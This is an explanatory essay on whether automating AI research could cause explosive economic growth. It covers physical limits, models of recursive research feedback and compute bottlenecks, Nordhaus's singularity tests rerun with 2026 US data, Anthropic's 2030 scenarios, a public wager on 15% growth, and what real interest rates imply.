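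Ideal conditions also never last, since one milligram of fruit fly that doubled every week would weigh 4.5 million tonnes after a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that flies, unlike factories, need no planning permission, but argues that engineers can plan ahead and evolution cannot. Engineers might, for example, accept slow growth at first to build equipment that later multiplies faster. This makes it hard to name a minimum doubling time. Still, the organisms show only that fast copying is possible in principle, and nobody has a design for an industrial system that could copy itself that fast.

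### Land, energy and heat

Even a very fast boom would eventually run into limits on Earth, such as land. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. If output per square kilometre stayed constant, the economy could double about six times before it covered all the habitable land. Taller buildings and factories at sea would allow more doublings.

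Energy leaves more room for growth. Trammell and Korinek report that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu give two inconsistent figures, about one thousandth and one ten-thousandth. The three estimates allow 10 to 13 doublings if energy use grows in line with output. Twelve doublings would take about 170 years if the economy doubled every 14 years, 21 years if it doubled every 21 months, and less than three months if it doubled every week, like a fruit fly population. After that, growth could continue only if each unit of output needed much less energy or industry moved into space.

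Erdil and Besiroglu allow for a hundredfold expansion, enough for about 17 years of explosive growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a hundredfold increase in energy use would require the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans. This assumes nearly perfect conversion. Panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would need about five times the area. At today's copper use per panel, the paper's example would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times the estimated total in known and undiscovered deposits. Builders would have to use poorer ores or other metals.

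Heat could become a problem before growth uses up the available sunlight. *GATE* includes warming from large-scale computation among the possible limits on growth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Before counting effects such as melting ice, extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would therefore warm it by roughly 0.7°C, and 10% would warm it by about 7°C. Starting from one five-thousandth of absorbed sunlight, energy use would reach 1% after five or six doublings and 10% after nine.

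Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than this, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight. Fusion reactors, or power beamed down from orbit, would add the full amount. Solar farms in space could in principle supply more than a billion times as much energy as people use now, but most of the industry using it would also have to be in space.

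## When automated research speeds up its own progress

If a set of factories takes two years to build a second set, and that set takes two years to build the next, output grows fast but at a constant rate. The rate keeps rising only if growth speeds up the process that produces it. Research can work this way, because better technology can help find the next improvement. AI research gets most of the attention because developers can use a better AI model to work on its successor almost immediately, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured first.

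### A faster rate and a rising rate

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which turns research effort into improvements in technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this version for AI:

improvement in A per year = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, measured in researchers. λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (in Hanson's equation, β was the exponent of capital). Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

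Steady progress therefore needs a growing research workforce. The steady growth rate of software is r times the growth rate of research effort, where r = λ/β. With r = 1, a staff that grows by 10% a year improves software by 10% a year.

Now let AI help, so that each 1% improvement in software adds m% to research effort. If human effort grows at the rate n, then

g = r × (n + m × g), which gives g = r × n / (1 − r × m)

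With r = 1 and n = 10%, growth is 10% a year when m is 0, 20% when m is 0.5 and 100% when m is 0.9. These rates are constant, but each would fall towards zero if the human staff stopped growing. When r × m is above one, no constant rate fits the equation, and progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed staff. This is Kremer's loop with software in place of population, and Hanson's learning-by-doing variant has a similar threshold.

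### When AI does all the research

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β.

Chan and colleagues worked through an example in September 2026 with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. At the recent pace of software progress, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The growth rate becomes ten times higher after log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine:

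4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The next table compares this case with a difference of zero and with a negative difference of the same size.

| | λ−β = 0.39 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
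| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 3.3 years |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Growth rate afterwards (start = 1) | 11 | 1 | 0.09 |

In the first column, all the later doublings together take less than two more months, so A becomes infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect this to happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

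If λ is below β, software still improves, but more and more slowly. Automation could nevertheless cause a temporary burst of progress by suddenly adding many researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research, so this could support about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once models reach expert level. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The 17-month figure leaves out this jump because it starts from today's pace. It also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data.

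### Evidence for the 0.39

The values of λ and β come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which compares past progress in three fields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of one. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third lies entirely above one, so the loop could still fade in the other two fields.

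A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while most models of this kind assume that λ is at most one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72 and the difference between λ and β shrinks to 0.28. Progress still accelerates, because that depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the difference determines how quickly, and the growth rate now takes about 23 months to rise tenfold.

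The data come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress the analysis credits to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimate of r too high. But most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Leaving out improvements at later stages would make the estimate too low.

The formula may also fail for a workforce of millions. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell criticizes standard models in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In practice, extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into useful pieces and combine the results. Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

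### How strong the loop is today

People still do part of the research, so the present strength of the loop depends on r × m. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates it using Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more effective computation, which means more training computation, better software or both. If r is 1, a model that scores one point higher must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive to supply the increase needed for the next point. The paper puts the actual gain at about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

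That makes r × m about 0.6. By the formula for g, the loop would eventually speed up software progress to about two and a half times its rate without AI's help, but the rate would not keep rising.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed growth rate of software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. They call their calculation very rough and think the loop has been getting stronger.

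### Better researchers and more of them

The simple formula treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this, because no number of first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of the first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on those tasks.

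Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back, as in the earlier task formula. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, two quantities must at least double:

- the supply of AI labour, which depends on efficiency
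- the most research that people could do with unlimited AI help, which depends on capability

The paper measures capability by the length of task that AI models complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling automates an estimated 60% of the remaining work. After subtracting gains from more computing power, the paper finds that the second quantity doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of research effort. The supply of AI labour doubles only 1.07 times for the same increase in effort, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold.

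The range for efficiency, 0.45 to 2.5, extends well below one. In simulations that vary all the inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. The paper warns against reading this as a probability, and the inputs are weak. The main source for efficiency is Gundlach and colleagues' very uncertain estimate of software progress. Better data on efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than better data on all the other inputs together.

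### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If experiments and researchers are complements, adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips achieves little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion at each elasticity. In the notation used here, it is

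| Elasticity between computing and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ > β |
| Exactly one | λ × (researchers' share of research costs) > β |
| Below one | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the middle condition requires researchers to account for at least 72% of costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about one third for this share. The last condition is very hard to meet, because research would then speed up even with a fixed human staff and no AI.

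Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity is 2.58, so computing and labor are strong substitutes and automated research could speed up its own progress.

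The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

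Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing used to train finished models. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which undermines the second estimate in particular. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, nine times as much as final training. The first estimate drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently, and a value below one would block the loop.

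It may be more useful to ask how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolations from very small models already work, and better methods might extend them. More efficient software does not remove the bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the newest models by the same factor.

### Rounds that take time

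The ninth doubling in the 17-month example takes two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Most of the late gains would therefore have to come from methods that avoid full retraining, such as improving a model after its main training. If each round instead took three months and added three months of progress at the pace reached when it began, nine doublings would take about 30 months under the same equation, and A would never become infinite.

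*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that each round probably has a minimum length. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a much faster constant rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off. A period of rising growth rates may therefore be followed by fast growth at a constant rate, as in Hanson's model.

Acceleration could also stop early if AI helps with only part of the work. In an example based on a formula from Cunningham and colleagues, two necessary processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model. If AI can improve only one of them, even unlimited progress on that one would only double overall efficiency.

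### From better software to more output

So far A has measured software efficiency, and an explosion in that is different from an explosion in GDP. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a model in which A stands for efficiency does not describe an explosion of intelligence either. In such a model, AI does the same work with less and less computing, but there may still be work it cannot do, especially where nobody can check the results automatically.

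Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which produce things people pay for. Automated research needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own progress. AI might therefore become extremely good at making training cheaper without getting much better at running a hospital.

Even software that could do all cognitive work would not by itself make output grow faster forever. In Jones and Tonetti's example, free cognitive work brings only a one-time gain in output.

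In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, AI affects the wider economy by speeding up research in other fields and by producing goods and services, and each effect strengthens the other. In Trammell and Korinek's formula with a fixed input, an extra percentage point of technical progress adds 1.5 points to growth while people do most of the work, and 20 points once machines do most of it.

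It is uncertain how much AI would speed up other research. Software tests are quick and cheap, but research in biology and materials science often depends on slow physical experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds little to output by 2030.

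### Feedback across several technologies

Higher output can also speed up research, because a richer economy can buy more chips and pay for more experiments. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this feedback loop with the ways progress in one technology helps research in others. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

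Growth in two technologies can keep accelerating even if it would slow down in each one alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Alone, each technology's growth rate would fall, because 0.6 is below one. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so their growth rates keep rising. For any number of technologies, the condition for rising growth rates is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects exceeds one, and in this example it is 1.1.

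In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure deserves much less weight than the finding that other sectors need so little automation, because the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, which has not happened, and because improvements to chips take years if they require a new factory.

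Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, judgement-based odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration. It puts the chance at about 50% for better software alone, which is the fastest loop, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips.

The economic loop can also work inside a single company. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening, although AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money. The loop therefore currently depends on investors' expectations as well as sales.

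### Data and capital

*Data-Driven Automation* describes a loop that does not need researchers. Firms generate data as a by-product of their work, and more data makes machines more productive and lets them take over more tasks. The extra output pays for more machines, which generate more data.

In the model, output becomes infinite at a finite date when machines both accumulate and keep learning from new data, even if tasks are strong complements and each extra piece of data helps less than the last. If the number of machines is fixed, growth dies out, and people hand over their remaining tasks ever more slowly. If machines accumulate but learn nothing new, growth stays finite. The model assumes that machines wear out but data never does, which is doubtful for data about products or working methods that firms later abandon.

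The all-capital economy described earlier saves 30% of its output and grows by 5% a year. If new data raises its output per unit of capital by 7% each time the capital stock doubles, its growth rate keeps rising but takes about 80 years to reach 15%. Until then, it grows more slowly than an economy with a constant growth rate of 15%.

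## Signs of acceleration, scenarios and wagers in late 2026

If any of these loops had begun to speed up the whole economy, official statistics should show it. Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data in the 2010s and concluded that an acceleration was not near. Since then the United States has started one of the largest investment booms in its history, so his tests are worth repeating with 2026 figures.

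### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates because information capital keeps improving and readily replaces labour. Several other things should change along the way. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists the six that Nordhaus checked in the version of the paper published in 2021:

1. Productivity growth should rise.
2. Capital's share of income should approach 100%.
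3. Capital should become much cheaper.
4. The capital stock should grow relative to output.
5. Computers, software and other information capital should make up more and more of all capital.
6. Wage growth should rise.

Four of the six tests failed. Total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1950s, and grew by only 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014. The price of capital other than computers was falling slowly. The capital stock was shrinking a little relative to output, and wage growth was slowing.

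The second and fifth tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of income had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace he observed, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information's share of capital was also rising, but would take more than a century to reach 80%.

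The list in a January 2017 draft left out capital prices and wages but included the elasticity of substitution, which gave no clear answer, and a check for errors in the statistics. If computers were improving faster than statisticians recorded, the industries that use them would seem to be getting more productive for no visible reason. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this up to 2014.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson praised the tests as a good standard for future work but noted that many other economic models of a singularity are possible. He asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

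### The tests with data for 2026

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Slowing | 2.4% over the past year, close to the long-run average |
| Capital's share of income | Rising, 80% around 2100 | 47%, a record, and still on course for about 2100 |
| Capital prices | Falling slowly outside computing | AI chips better value, memory chips more expensive |
| Capital relative to output | Falling slowly | Data centres will push it up a little |
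| Information's share of capital | Rising, more than 100 years to go | Probably rising faster |
| Wage growth | Slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% over the past year |

The productivity figures have improved most. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But that figure covers only one quarter, and the first estimate was 3.6%. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has recovered from a slump and is now slightly above its long-run average.

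The recovery may also have little to do with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Manufacturing, where robots should eventually matter most, shows no improvement. Its output per hour fell by 0.1% over the past year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

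Workers' share of income in the same business sector fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counts everything else as capital income, which makes capital's share 47.3%. If that share rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, the rate he used, it will reach 80% in about 70 years, or 2096, which is close to his original date.

Two of the tests depend on how much the United States invests in data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that its investment in AI will average 3.6% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway or telecommunications booms took. Over eight years, that adds up to 29% of one year's output, while the whole capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. Even if none of the new equipment wore out and other capital kept pace with the economy, the capital stock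 would rise to only about 3.8 years of output.

Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus. By the same arithmetic, it could raise information capital's share of the capital stock by about five percentage points by 2032, or by less once old chips are scrapped. That would reverse the decline in computers' share that Nordhaus noticed, but information capital would still be far from dominant.

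In Nordhaus's model, capital should get cheaper as machines multiply. The evidence for this is mixed. AI chips offer more performance per dollar each year, but Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data-centre inputs have become more expensive, and rents for the best AI chips have also risen. Wages clearly fail the test, since real hourly pay grew by 0.7% over the past year while productivity grew by 2.4%.

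### How data centres affect GDP

The latest growth figures look more dramatic than the tests. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. At that rate the economy would double in 16 or 17 years. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes an upward revision from 3.4% to AI construction, software investment and consumer spending.

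One quarter is a poor guide, however. Growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, so the average over four quarters was about 2.2%, which implies a doubling time of 32 years. Revisions can also be large. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) had put second-quarter growth at only 1.5%. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1%, so growth over the past year was below average despite the boom.

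Computers add to GDP before anyone uses them, because GDP counts machines and buildings as investment when they are produced. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which about $5.5 billion is computing equipment. If all that equipment is imported, the campus adds only $2.7 billion to American GDP, because imports are subtracted. The equipment adds to GDP in the countries that make it, so the boom raises world output more than American output.

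This effect on growth lasts only while investment keeps rising. If spending on data centres climbs from 1% of output to 4% over three years, and everything is made domestically, it adds about one percentage point a year to growth. If spending then stays at 4%, it adds nothing more, and if it drops back to 1%, it reduces growth.

The benefits of using the computers arrive later and are harder to see. If a bank buys computing to process loans, GDP does not count the computing separately, because it is an input to the bank's services. Output rises only if the bank provides more or better services, or if the employees it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Either change usually requires reorganising work, which takes longer than installing a server. When people use free AI at home, most of the benefit never appears in GDP.

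In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that data-centre construction had raised GDP by about 0.3% by November. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, he estimated that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The GDP figures are changes in its level, not its growth rate, and 0.6% is about three months of growth at the past year's pace.

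Imports are the main reason the effect is so small. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand also pushed up interest rates, which held back housing construction. Furman leaves out any productivity gain from AI and considers the signs of one "debatable and not large". The estimate comes from a single model, but Econbrowser also finds that imports offset much of AI investment's contribution.

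Kurzweil's 2001 forecast of growth above 3.5% without inflation is a warning against reading too much into such a boom. Growth passed 3.5% in the third quarter of 2026, but not over the year as a whole, and consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier. The economist Arnold Kling built on similar hopes in his scenarios for 2025, described by the Foundation for American Innovation, in which AGI decided whether Americans could afford retirement. If AGI succeeded and the government cut benefits, prudent households could easily save enough for their own pensions and health care. If it failed and benefits stayed on their existing path, the economy and the political system would collapse. By 2025, growth had not taken off and the collapse had not happened.

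### Whether official data can give a warning

One objection to Nordhaus's tests is that the trends they track may show very little sign of acceleration until machines can do a wide range of work. Whether this objection holds depends on how automation happens.

In Nordhaus's simulation, capital gradually replaces labour, and its share of income climbs for decades before growth takes off, so a slow rise in the share is evidence that an acceleration is far away. But when a machine takes over a whole task, all the pay the worker used to get for it goes to the machine's owner, even if the firm saves hardly any money. If machines took over many tasks within a few years, capital's share could jump without a long warning period.

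Current use of AI is also too small to show up clearly in the official data. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work on those tasks, so it played a part in 1.4% of all work. If AI made that work about 40% more productive, total factor productivity rose by roughly 0.3% altogether, which is hard to detect among revisions of this size. Carollo and colleagues also find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

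The objection is strong against Nordhaus's dates, which assume that past trends continue, but weaker against his broader conclusion. A reply to *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that growth tends to change gradually, so after about 40 years of relative stagnation we should expect a further delay of at least 20 to 40 years. That is a reasonable inference from history, but it helps little in judging a technology that could replace labour directly. The tests can detect an acceleration that has started, but they are poor at ruling out one that depends on abilities machines do not yet have.

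The share of work done with AI should give an earlier signal than GDP. It would have to double about every nine or ten months to rise from 1.4% to 30%, the figure in Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, by the start of 2030.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues divide the economy into cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, and all other jobs. About 62% of American workers have cognitive jobs, and the researchers assume that AI affects only those. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can help with, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks it creates. The researchers assume that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

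| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
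| Growth rate over the previous year (continuous) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The labour share here covers the whole economy, so it is not comparable with the 52.7% for American business.

To a first approximation, the gain in total factor productivity is

labour share × tasks affected × use of AI × gain per task

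where the last term is a natural logarithm. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%. GDP rises by much more, 8.3%, because firms respond by adding capital. The capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would have been without AI, and 56% larger in the extreme scenario.

Growth of 15.4% would double output every four and a half years if it lasted, but it is unlikely to last in this model. It comes from handing cognitive work over to AI very quickly, and the supply of such work is limited. Once AI does nearly all of it, growth should fall back, because the other jobs still need people. The extreme scenario is therefore more like a large one-time gain in output than a permanently higher growth rate.

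Almost all of that gain goes to owners of capital. Total labour income in 2030 is about what it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else better off.

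#### What could change the results

Research has little effect in the model because its share of GDP rises at the same pace with or without AI. AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. In the extreme scenario, the growth of ideas rises from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Davidson and colleagues in which automated research causes explosive growth, so the results differ because of the assumptions, not because the authors disagree. The scenarios mostly leave out the feedback loops in that paper, so they cannot count as evidence against them.

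The supply of capital matters a great deal. The baseline assumes that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital makes 3% more capital available. In the extreme scenario, other values give very different results:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% |
| 3% (baseline) | +32% | +10% | 45% |
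| No limit | +43% | +30% | 49% |

Workers receive less of the gain when capital is scarce, because its owners can charge more for it. If investors can add as much capital as firms want at the old price, competition among them passes the gain on to workers. Korinek and colleagues assumed that supply would respond fairly strongly to demand, because suppliers can build computing capacity within a year or two. The 2026 chip shortage suggests that supply could be tighter than they assumed, at least for a while.

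The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Its projections are therefore probably too low for growth and too high for wages in physical jobs. If those wages rose by a third, firms would have a much stronger reason to buy robots.

Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute. The company sells the technology under study, and the estimate of how many tasks AI affects uses data on how people use its Claude models. That is a reason for caution, although a forecast of 12% unemployment does not obviously promote its products. In its public guide to the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic thanks outside economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Moll, who commented on a draft without endorsing it. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. Others thought the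 modest one understated effects already visible in the data, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

#### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August. Respondents predicted what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. When the researchers ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% a year by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 10%.

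The model calculated these growth rates from respondents' opinions about AI, so they are not the public's own growth forecasts. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation. Opinions also differed widely, with about 30% of respondents expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suited it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet a total of $60,000 on very fast growth. Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against it. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

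MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win their bet if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population.

The odds are four to one. If the chance of such growth is p, each dollar staked on it earns 4 × p and loses 1 − p on average, so the bet breaks even at p = 20%. This figure, which the document calls the implied probability, is the boundary between the two sides. Someone betting for the money should think fast growth more than 20% likely if they bet on it and less than 20% likely if they bet against it. The 20% isn't a market estimate, because the bettors are five people who chose to take part, and motives other than money matter too. For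 example, if MacAskill wins, Moll must give the $40,000 to an AI safety charity of MacAskill's choice.

Fifteen per cent is a high threshold. The fastest growth in American GDP during the internet boom of the 1990s was 4.7%, in 1999. If output per person grew by 10% a year from now until the end of 2033, it would nearly double, and Moll and Ho would still win. Their winning would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had a large effect on growth. The other side would narrowly win under Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which a continuous growth rate of 15.4% equals 16.6% a year, or about 16% per person.

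### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have proposed using interest rates to find out what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many investors expected a boom, lenders would therefore demand higher interest after inflation, known as the real interest rate. A standard formula is

real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth in consumption per person

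where ρ measures impatience and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With θ = 1, a person whose income doubles values an extra dollar half as much. If ρ is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If consumption grows by 30% a year, a continuous rate of 26%, the real interest rate is 27%.

Fear of a catastrophe would also raise interest rates, since people save less if they may not live to spend the money. A 5% yearly chance of human extinction would add about five percentage points to rates. Low rates would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither a boom nor a catastrophe.

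In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation. Brown describes borrowing costs as higher in November 2026, but consumer prices were rising by 3.8%, so part of those costs only compensated lenders for inflation. A real rate of about 2.5% fits ordinary growth, but investors confident of a long explosion in growth would demand a much higher one.

However, such rates cannot rule out a substantial chance of one. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years shows why. If explosive growth happens first, investors will be so rich that the payment will be worth almost nothing to them. A 20% chance of this lowers the bond's price today by at most 20%, if nothing changes in the other cases. Spread over 30 years, that adds at most about 0.7 percentage points to the interest rate.

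| Chance of explosive growth well before the bond pays | Most it can add to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

The effects in the first few rows would be hard to detect, because real rates move that much for other reasons. The 30-year real rate was slightly below zero at the end of 2021 and rose by more than two percentage points over the next two years, mainly as central banks fought inflation. A single year of 15% growth would be even harder to detect, because in this formula it would add only about 0.4 points to the 30-year rate, even if investors were certain of it. Bond prices therefore provide little evidence about who will win Moll's bet.

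High share prices are compatible with low interest rates, because investors may expect AI companies to earn large profits in an economy that grows at an ordinary pace. The test measures only what investors believe, and they can be wrong.

Korinek and colleagues' model omits the formula's link between growth and the return on capital. In the extreme scenario, the return after depreciation rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% while the economy grows by more than 15% a year. They acknowledge that including the link could raise the return substantially. If people demanded much higher returns before they would save, capital would be scarcer, and the results would probably move towards the first row of the table on capital supply, with a smaller gain in GDP and lower wages.
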